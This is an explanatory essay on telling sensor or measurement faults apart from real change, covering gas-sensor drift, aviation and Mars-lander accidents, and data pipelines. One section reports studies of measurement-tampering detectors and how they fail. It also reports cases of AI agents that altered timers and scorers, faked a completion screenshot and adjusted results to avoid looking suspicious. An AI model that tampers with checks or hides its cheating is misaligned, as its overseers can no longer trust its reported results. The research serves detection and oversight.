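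The most widely used dataset of this kind contains 13,910 recordings of six gases by 16 sensors, made in California between 2008 and 2011. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of testing on it hides the drift. Researchers often split the recordings at random, so a program that identifies gases is tested on recordings from the same weeks as its training data. Schaller and colleagues instead trained on the first five of the ten batches and tested on the last five. The scores below account for both missed and false identifications, and the best possible score is 1.

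| Method | Random split | Later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Ensemble designed for this dataset's drift | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Schaller and colleagues' automated method | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Knowing that the sensor is at fault is not enough to correct its readings. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small network on the first batch and got 38.7% of the later recordings right. Adapting it to each later batch without labels did not help (37.5%). With labels for 20% of each batch it reached 47.9%, though five repetitions were too few to establish the gain statistically. Training on all the earlier batches, which included labelled examples of most of the drift so far, gave 89.0% with no other compensation. Labelled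 recordings seem to matter more here than the method of adaptation.

Even when the gases are known, the order in which they are released can make sensor drift hard to separate from a response to the gas. Another popular dataset contains 18,000 recordings from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel, made over 16 months. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) found that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart. Because the sensors drifted, their state could be used to infer roughly when a recording was made, and therefore which gas was used. A simple classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel.

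Subtracting each sensor's starting value, the standard correction for drift, did not solve this. Accuracy rose from chance level to clearly above it within five seconds, with no gas present, because the sensors' drift within a recording also varied with the date. Dennler and colleagues then selected the least affected sensors and three gases recorded close together in time. With the starting values subtracted, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived and then rose to just over 60%. The team counted 17 publications whose results the problem may have inflated.

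*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) evaluates its method on this dataset and describes recordings made 4 metres from the source as the most extreme case of drift. But a sensor farther from the source receives less gas, so its weaker reading is correct. Calling this drift makes some sense if the task is only to name the gas, but a robot that has to find a leak needs the information in the weaker reading.

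A newer dataset avoids the main flaw because it includes every substance on every measurement day. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, exposed 62 sensors to three substances on 39 days over a year. Before each sample they passed clean air over the sensors, which gives a reading for a known state of the world. Over the year, the standard deviation of that reading was 26% to 41% of its mean, depending on the sensor, but within a day it was about 1% or less.

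It is no longer possible to identify the substance from the date, but it might be possible from the time of day. Wörner and colleagues measured the samples in the same order every day to keep conditions comparable, so any drift that follows the same pattern each day is still correlated with the substance. The within-day variation suggests that this effect is small. Trying to identify the substance using only readings of the clean air before each sample, as Dennler and colleagues did, would show whether the effect matters.

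## Experiments on detecting measurements altered by an AI system

Gas sensors drift because they age, whereas an AI system that earns reward from measurements has an incentive to alter them. It may alter several at once so that they agree. In measurement tampering, the system makes all the measurements show a good outcome that did not occur.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test whether a program can detect such tampering. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The detector must separate real successes from false ones among the examples in which every measurement is positive. It has true labels only for simple examples, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. Some measurements in the harder examples may be false, and the training data doesn't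 identify them. The researchers have true labels for these examples too, but use them only to score the detectors and to train one comparison detector, which serves as an upper bound on the others' performance.

### The diamond in the vault

One dataset consists of short computer programs that each start with a diamond in a vault. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the vault's contents or the code that inspects them. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printed list of the contents.

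| What happens | Shine | Hardness | List | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber takes the diamond | No | No | No | Gone |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| The robber takes the diamond, leaving an equally hard rock | No | Yes | No | Gone |
| The same, but the protector has also altered the other two checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gone |

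The last row is a false success. Roger and colleagues generated thousands of such programs by writing 105 templates for actions and combining them at random. The simple examples use only the 29 templates that can't make every measurement positive once the diamond is gone. The 20,000 harder training examples contain about 8,000 real successes, 2,000 false ones, 7,000 examples with only negative measurements and 3,000 with both positive and negative ones.

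In O = f(S; θ), the diamond belongs to S and the code that inspects the vault belongs to θ. A detector could score well by detecting either whether the diamond is there or whether something has interfered with the checks. The two answers differ when the diamond is safe but a check would have been positive even without it. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of the test set because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two a detector has learned to detect.

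### Learning from measurements that disagree

The simplest approach is to train a language model on the simple examples and hope that it learns to detect whether the diamond is present. But it may learn to predict the measurements instead, since they always match the diamond's presence in those examples. Another baseline trains the model to predict the measurements in all the examples, which could help if the model is more confident about real successes than about false ones.

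Roger and colleagues' most successful method starts with a model trained to predict the measurements. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to separate the simple examples, which involve no tampering, from harder examples whose measurements disagree. They then use the probe to rank harder examples in which every measurement is positive, a kind absent from its training data.

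A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, cite the probe's original scores as 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on a set of stories. When they repeated the experiment, they got 0.985 and 0.961, and they suspect that random differences in training caused the difference.

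If the detector's ratings of real and false successes follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.95 means that a threshold rejecting 95% of the false successes also rejects about 25% of the real ones. Out of 400 real and 100 false successes, 300 real and 5 false would pass, so the share of false ones would fall from 20% to under 2%. With a score of 0.985, rejecting 95% of the false successes would mean losing only about 8% of the real ones.

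The probe did less well on the other datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Probe's result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed list | Well above the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, by phone and of transactions | Best method, but well below the ceiling |
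| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | Above the baselines, but below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Below the baselines |

The 2023 paper describes the diamond detectors as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. On the function dataset, the model had difficulty even predicting the test results, which limited the performance of every method.

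### When disagreement is a clue

If the robber takes the diamond without trying to hide the theft, all three measurements become negative, but if someone tries to hide it and only partly succeeds, some stay positive. Disagreement among the measurements is therefore good evidence of attempted tampering, as long as innocent events rarely cause it.

That condition fails in two of the datasets. An incorrect function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, and an edited text can contain a prediction but no film reference by chance. Roger and colleagues consider these datasets less realistic for this reason, but they could not tell whether this or a flaw in the methods explains the poor results.

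Complete tampering removes the disagreement, just as a common-mode fault leaves faulty sensors in agreement. The probe can then work only if complete tampering resembles incomplete tampering in the model's activations. It failed on a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor's checks would conflict or reveal tampering. Roger and colleagues think it had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, which is absent when a deception succeeds. Some versions that trained the whole model from the start, instead of adding a probe, scored 0.90 to 0.95.

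If an AI system always succeeded at tampering, there would also be no disagreements to train the probe on. Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, does not need them. It trains two classifiers that agree on the simple examples and confidently disagree on some of the harder ones, so that one may track the diamond and the other the measurements. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond programs. On the stories, it beat the baselines but not the probe.

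The user of ACE must set a minimum for how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, about the true share of false successes. They propose a way to estimate this share from unlabelled data, but they tested it on images and chose its cut-off using the true answers.

### Recognising tampering by its mechanism

Tampering might also be detectable without relying on failed attempts. When the diamond is safe, all three measurements are positive for a single reason, the same one as in the simple examples. If the diamond is gone but the measurements are still positive, something else has to make each one positive. A model that predicts the measurements accurately may reproduce this difference, so tampering could be detected from its internal computation even when its predictions are the same in both cases.

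Roger and colleagues designed one of their methods, exclusion fine-tuning, around this idea. It scored 0.89 on the diamond programs, but a version with only one of its two parts scored 0.90, so they concluded that the idea probably doesn't explain the result. In another test, they replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, and the detectors' scores barely changed. This suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the dataset and little on prior knowledge of code.

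Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related idea. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned normal activations from easy questions with four of the first 16 names. They then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The table gives average scores across detectors, on the same scale as before.

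| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer, one detector still scored 0.84 on average with Mistral, so it often detected a different route to the same answer. Some of that signal could have come from the names in the prompts. Most detectors scored higher in an earlier version of the test with only two names, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that they were responding to the name. The population questions were also flawed, because the balance of correct answers changed sharply between the easy and hard sets. No detector worked for every model and task.

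A more basic objection is that there may be no efficient general way to tell two mechanisms apart. Fermat's test for prime numbers shows how this could happen. It checks whether n divides aⁿ − a for a chosen number a. With a = 2, the number 5 passes because 2⁵ − 2 = 30, and 6 fails because 2⁶ − 2 = 62. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

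A program that searches for a prime with some rare property, using only Fermat's test to check for primality, may return a composite number like 561 and have no way to detect the mistake. Similarly, an AI system that searches for actions it predicts will make the measurements positive could choose one that tampers with them. Its predictions might not distinguish that action from one that produces the outcome being measured.

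One reply is that other fast tests separate primes from numbers like 561, so the example doesn't prove that some mechanisms are impossible to distinguish. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found those tests, and an AI system might likewise learn the weaker test first. Another reply is that a system that tampers deliberately must distinguish altering a camera from protecting a diamond, so its activations should contain that information. This doesn't cover a system that finds a way to tamper by searching through actions. Designers could also add varied sensors to try to make tampering harder than the task itself, which wouldn't require a general method for recognising mechanisms.

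*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a 2023 post by the team behind the four datasets, compares tampering with the wider problem of training a strong model under a supervisor who understands less than the model. The team expects tampering to be easier to detect because it has a structure that a detector can exploit, but admits that it has no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has that structure.

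A reader commenting on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* makes a similar criticism of the definition and also doubts that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues partly accept this limit. They expect the approach to work for concrete short-term results, such as whether a power plant produced electricity, but to be much less useful for judging research whose value may take years to emerge.

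### Models that altered tests, timers and scores

Researchers constructed the examples in the four datasets, but AI models have also altered measurements on their own. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases that the evaluation organisation METR found while testing OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. In other cases, o3 changed how the scoring system compared answers or made the system report success every time.

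A running time near zero is itself a clue that the measurement was altered, because real computation takes time. In one set of tasks, METR looked for unusually high scores and inspected those runs by hand. In another, where scores could not exceed 1, it used a second AI model to flag suspicious runs for people to review.

METR compared the two methods on runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the AI monitor alone found two more, and the high-score method alone found one more. If the methods' misses were unrelated, the estimated total would be about six cases, including one that neither method found. This estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and it would be too low if both methods tended to miss the same ones.

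METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in a second set, perhaps because the model could see the entire scoring program there. On one task in that set, o3 cheated in every run. When METR asked o3 whether one plan to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, so it could distinguish the intended solution from the altered measurement, at least in that case. For some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did follow the user's intention.

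In 2026 METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises the findings, which include 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived their operators or both. On the hardest evaluation tasks, agents cheated in 16% of successful runs. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had completed the task.

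Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result would not look implausibly precise. This removed the kind of clue, an unusually good result, that had helped METR find o3's cheating.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents still often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. It cites a finding that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of such episodes. A monitor that looks only for such rationales would miss the other 28%.

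### What hand-built examples leave out

With METR's cases, nobody knows how much cheating went undetected. A hand-built dataset has a true label for every example, so researchers can count a detector's mistakes and compare methods fairly. They can also use it to show that a model's activations contain enough information to separate real from false successes of the kinds in the dataset. Roger and colleagues found that their detectors worked about as well on diamond programs with actions left out of training, but the same people had written both sets of actions.

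The datasets are less informative about a model that learns to tamper, because the researchers produced the 3,000 diamond programs with conflicting measurements by combining actions at random. Rewarding a model only when every measurement is positive discourages it from producing such conflicts. As the model improves, it may produce many complete deceptions and few of the partial ones that the probe needs for training. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that a model could generate them in a safe test environment after training with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements.

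The examples used by Roger and colleagues stayed the same whatever the detectors did. If developers use a detector's verdicts to train a model, the model may learn to tamper in ways the detector misses. METR warns of this and suggests fixing the weakness in the scoring program instead of penalising the model when a monitor catches it tampering. For future experiments, Roger and colleagues propose training a model with an incentive to tamper, then measuring how well it does the real task and how often it still tampers when a detector's verdicts affect its reward.

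## Accident investigations of aircraft and spacecraft

In an experiment, researchers know why a reading changed because they caused the change. Accident investigators have to work it out afterwards from flight recorders, wreckage and tests. Their reports describe in detail what the instruments showed, what was true, and what the crew or the software concluded. But investigators mostly study flights that ended badly. When a crew correctly blames a faulty sensor and lands safely, there may be no investigation, so accident reports can't show how often people or computers correctly distinguish a sensor fault from a real change.

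### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the plane's Pitot probes. These probes face the oncoming air and measure its pressure, which a computer compares with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the plane's speed. Ice in a probe makes the two pressures nearly equal, so the calculated speed falls.

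The A330 has three pitot probes, each connected to its own computer, which calculates an airspeed. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. This protects against one bad probe but not against a common-mode fault like the one on Air France 447, where all three speeds began to fall within about four seconds.

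As a further check for this case, the computers stop using the airspeed if it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which would require a deceleration of more than 1.5 g. At 2:10:05 this check detected the problem. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The software had correctly handled the change as a probe fault, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, and the pilots received no message that the airspeeds were unreliable.

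The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16 one of the two co-pilots said "we've lost the speeds", so the crew had also noticed the problem. Neither pilot called for Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives pitch angles and thrust settings that keep the plane in level flight without a speed reading. The co-pilot at the controls had already begun to raise the nose, perhaps partly because the blocked probes had made the displayed altitude fall by about 330 feet.

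BEA gives an example of how an iced probe affects other readings, for an A330 flying into a 30-knot headwind:

| Quantity | True value | Value with an iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed used by the pilots | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | About 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The computer calculates the wind from the difference between airspeed and ground speed, and the ground speed comes from sensors that don't use the probes. A headwind can't become a 249-knot tailwind within seconds, so the calculated change is strong evidence that the probe's reading is wrong.

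The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed again. By then the plane was climbing towards 38,000 feet and losing speed. A stall warning started at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is so steep that the wings lose much of their lift.

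This warning was correct, but the crew never mentioned it. The BEA suggests that two brief stall warnings a little earlier may have made it seem unreliable, and that the pilot may have interpreted the noise and shaking as signs of flying too fast. If so, after experiencing a real instrument fault, the crew doubted an instrument that was working correctly.

The software then failed in a similar way. It treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. The plane was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds were so low that the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the software treated the readings as valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he then raised the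 nose and the warning stopped. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28.

BEA also examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, without an accident. All the planes stayed within their safe limits, although four crews did not identify the problem and there was no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for it. On two of the flights, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong. These cases can't provide a reliable rate because, according to BEA, crews often report such incidents too vaguely for anyone to analyse them.

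Analysis of icing incidents had led to wind-tunnel tests, new safety directives and the replacement of certain probes. According to BEA, the analysis had not identified crews' repeated failure to use the procedure as a risk. BEA recommended training pilots to recover from high-altitude stalls and changing the certification criteria for equipment exposed to high-altitude ice. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which the pilots of Air France 447 did not have.

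### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. A system called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The original version of MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had earlier fitted a refurbished sensor on the left side of the plane, and it read about 21 degrees too high. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that the refurbishing company had miscalibrated the sensor and that the airline's mechanic did not discover the error after installation.

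A comparison with the right-hand sensor could have exposed the error. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, each of the plane's two flight-control computers had access to the other's data, but the design did not allow it to use them. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, confirms that the faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS. The software therefore responded to a wrong reading as if the plane were about to stall.

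The crew also had no direct indication that the two sensors disagreed, because the alert for this was not working, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Similar problems had occurred on the plane's previous flight, but without the alert, that crew could not report a disagreement between the sensors. Their entry in the maintenance records was also incomplete, and the faulty sensor was still in place for the next flight.

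Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time on 10 March 2019 and crashed at 08:44, killing 157 people. According to Aviation Safety Network, the left and right sensors began to disagree at 08:38:44, ten seconds after the plane's nose had lifted. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) found that the left sensor's reading was wrong. The wrong reading also set off the left stick shaker, which vibrates a pilot's control column to warn of a stall, until near the end of the flight. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the final report's conclusion that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of the wrong reading.

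The long stall warning on Air France 447 was true, but the one on Ethiopian 302 was false. Pilots who always believed such a warning, or always blamed the sensor, would have been wrong on one of these flights.

Investigators agree that the left sensor on Ethiopian 302 gave false readings but disagree about why. AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023) reports that the Ethiopian authorities blame an electrical problem. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, disputes this and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, the part that turns with the airflow.

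Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* summarises the evidence for a bird strike. When the left angle-of-attack reading jumped, the plane also registered a failure in the vane's heating circuit, as it would if the vane had snapped off. This failure was a separate clue that the sensor had changed, not the angle of attack itself. Wind-tunnel tests by Collins Aerospace reproduced the jump.

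The NTSB says it gave this evidence to the Ethiopian investigators, who left it out of their final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that the NTSB and BEA both criticised the report for omitting information from the flight recorders. An official investigation can therefore give an incomplete account of what the crew knew and did.

According to Flightradar24, the 737 MAX was grounded worldwide for 20 months while Boeing and regulators made changes. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but that isn't necessary because pilots can fly the plane without MCAS.

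### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars after its software calculated that it was below the ground. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives the findings of the agency's inquiry, including this sequence of events:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, which makes the lander swing so fast that its rotation sensor reaches its limit |
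| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and begins to measure the distance to the ground correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data, although a consistency check has failed for more than five seconds |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The landing thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at a true altitude of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

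The rotation sensor on the Schiaparelli lander was working normally. When a sensor reaches its limit, its reading shows only that the true value is at least that high, and Schiaparelli's sensor set a flag to indicate this. But while the flag was set, the software assumed the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The software added up this false rotation and calculated an orientation that was off by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

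The software estimated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance d by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt:

altitude = d × cos(tilt)

If the lander is upright, the cosine is 1 and the altitude equals the distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km. The software used the estimated altitude to decide when to release the parachute and turn off the thrusters. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says that the thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds instead of three.

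The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but Lakdawalla (2016) quotes the agency as saying that the saturation lasted about one second. At the same rate of error, 15 milliseconds would have produced an orientation error of only about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The software detected that the radar data did not match the estimates from the rotation sensor and accelerometers, but its designers had considered only radar faults as a cause. Since the lander could not land without the radar, they had programmed it to use the radar data anyway after a delay. The program did not check the estimated orientation, although a radar pointing at the sky, as that estimate implied, could not have received echoes from the ground.

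The inquiry recommended several checks that would have rejected the false altitude. For example, software could reject an altitude that is negative or that falls from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and could compare the altitude with the planned timeline of the descent. Rejecting the false value would not have been enough to land safely, so the inquiry also recommended backup modes. It believed that Schiaparelli could have used its radar to work out which way was down and perhaps still have landed. The design of the follow-up mission, then planned for 2020, included two rotation sensors, and the inquiry recommended making full use of both.

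The designers' computer model underestimated how violently the parachute would move, so they did not expect the sensor to reach its limit. Many of the simulations NASA ran after the crash produced rotation beyond that limit. The European team's simulations before the flight could not independently check whether the sensor would stay within its limit, because they used the same parachute model.

### Spoofed satellite navigation

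An aircraft can also receive false information even when its sensors and software work as designed. In satellite-navigation spoofing, a transmitter imitates the signals of navigation satellites, so the receiver calculates a false position. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), by CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, explains that real satellite signals are easy to disrupt because they are extremely weak.

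Interference is now common. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, counts about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, or about 49 per 1,000 flights. Rediff's *GPS Interference* reports IATA's estimate that the rate rose from 31 per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025. Aircraft recorded the underlying data, so the figures don't depend on crews filing reports. But they also include jamming, which blocks the signal without replacing it, and they may miss cases in which a receiver reports a false position without losing the signal.

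Some spoofing is easy to detect because it makes an aircraft appear to jump. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, looks for pairs of positions that would require an impossible speed. An airliner that seems to travel 50 km in ten seconds, for example, would have to be flying at 18,000 km/h.

A gradual change can pass this test. If a false signal adds 5 metres per second to the apparent speed of an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the apparent speed is only 2% too high, but the position is wrong by 3 km after ten minutes. Avi-Go reports that IATA has observed a shift from obvious jumps towards this kind of gradual drift.

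Many receivers also check whether signals from different satellites are consistent. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* notes that this check detects only some attacks. If a transmitter imitates all the satellites consistently, the signals all indicate the same false position, as in a common-mode fault.

Crews therefore need information that doesn't rely on satellites. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) describes crews cross-checking several navigation sources and switching to alternative procedures, which quickly increases their workload. RTÉ's list of alternatives includes inertial navigation (tracking a plane's movement with onboard sensors), ground-based radio beacons and help from air traffic control.

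A crew that identifies spoofing may still be unable to remove its effects. ICAO's *GNSS Vulnerabilities Threats* (2026), a presentation from the UN's aviation agency, lists many systems that can fail together, including weather radar, communications and position reporting. It also warns that crews may be unable to disconnect GPS from the aircraft's other systems. A false position can make the ground-proximity system warn of terrain that isn't there, but if the crew switches the system off, they also lose true warnings.

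## Operating records of data pipelines and measurement networks

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects raw records, cleans them and computes a model's inputs, called features. It is part of the observation channel, so a fault in it can change the readings when nothing has happened in the world. Wrong values spread through a company's software much as a false satellite position can spread from an aircraft's receiver to its radar and terrain warnings. Often nothing crashes, and the model keeps making predictions from the wrong numbers.

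### How software imitates a change in the world

Suppose a company records how customers use its app. Each of these faults produces records that could also be true:

| Fault | What the records show | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The app logs time in seconds instead of minutes | Visits 60 times as long | Much heavier use |
| A parser can't read a new log format | Fewer visits | Customers losing interest |
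| A program stores missing purchase totals as 0 | More customers who bought nothing | Falling sales |
| A nightly job fails and leaves the old table in place | The same values as yesterday | No change |

The third fault can be avoided by leaving a missing value blank instead of recording it as zero, because a blank shows that the value is missing. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a rule that teams must mark missing values consistently instead of replacing them with placeholder numbers.

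The last fault hides a real change instead of imitating one. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, found that most of the feature values used in a given prediction described what customers had done two or three days earlier, although its training data assumed a one-day delay. Some much older values also remained in the database that supplies the features, which lowered the share of missing values. The fault would therefore have improved the readings of a monitor that counts missing values.

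A wrong value may cause no visible harm until it is far from its source. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* gives the example of a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them promotions. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer opens the app 10 times a day, and the model flags anyone whose seven-day average is below 6 as at risk. An app update changes the log format, and the parser now reads only 4 of the 10 visits. The average falls by 6/7 of a visit each day, to 5.7 on the fifth day. The model then predicts that a loyal customer is leaving, and the company sends a discount. If the customer stays, as they would have without the discount, the promotion appears successful in the records.

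Uber's *D3 an automated system to detect data drifts* reports that an experiment in the app changed how the app logged fares, and one component of the fare went missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. Uber used this data to train the models that set fares. A data scientist found the problem manually after 45 days. Uber estimated from simulations with corrupted data that such an incident would cost millions of dollars in revenue.

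Uber took five times as long, on average, to detect partial data loss as to detect incidents caused by outright failures of the pipeline or its infrastructure. One reason is that a problem affecting few sessions barely changes the overall average. If 2% of sessions use a new app version and the share of blanks in that version jumps from 1% to 40%, the overall share rises only to 1.8%. Uber therefore monitors each city and app version separately, which also helps identify the cause. A jump confined to one app version suggests a software problem, whereas a jump confined to one city could be a local event or a faulty launch there. Uber reports that the average time to detection fell to two days.

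### How often the pipeline is to blame

Google has published the longest record. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that 60 of 96 were not specific to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that the review classed 30% of the outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems", meaning systems spread over many computers. Typical causes were overloaded servers and badly tested software releases.

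These figures are shares of outages, and an outage can stop a model from updating without putting false values into its inputs. They still show that an engineer who looks only for changes in the world or flaws in the model will miss many ordinary causes.

Newer figures mostly concern how people discover failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning that only audits, complaints or manual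 review revealed them. The 36 cases extend well beyond pipelines and include a lawyer who cited court cases invented by ChatGPT.

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey, found that problems with the accuracy of a model's outputs made up 38% of the issues practitioners reported. This figure combines changes in the world with faults in the data pipeline, since the causes practitioners named included both changes in users' behavior and badly formatted data.

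This section has no figure for the share of changed readings that are caused by pipelines, and incident records may not be able to provide one. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, argues that silent failures are under-represented in such records because most companies have no way to notice them.

### What each check can rule out

The Google paper *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in input data can cancel the benefits of better training methods, so data need as much care as the algorithm. Engineers use several checks, each of which rules out a different group of causes.

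| Check | A pass rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check: are the columns, types and ranges as declared? | Renamed columns, text in place of numbers, impossible values | Plausible but false values |
| Training against serving: do both routes compute the same feature for the same record? | A difference between the two routes | A fault upstream of both |
| Version records: did any code, setting or model change at that time? | A change in anything the records cover | Other teams' software, failed jobs, ageing sensors |
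| Replay: does today's pipeline give the old result for saved old inputs? | A change in how the pipeline treats those inputs | New kinds of input, faults before the saved point |

A schema that allows ages from 18 to 100 will reject an age of 0 but accept a default of 35. If engineers compare only the distributions of training and serving data, a difference could be due to new customers. They can rule this out by computing the same customer's features through both the training and serving pipelines.

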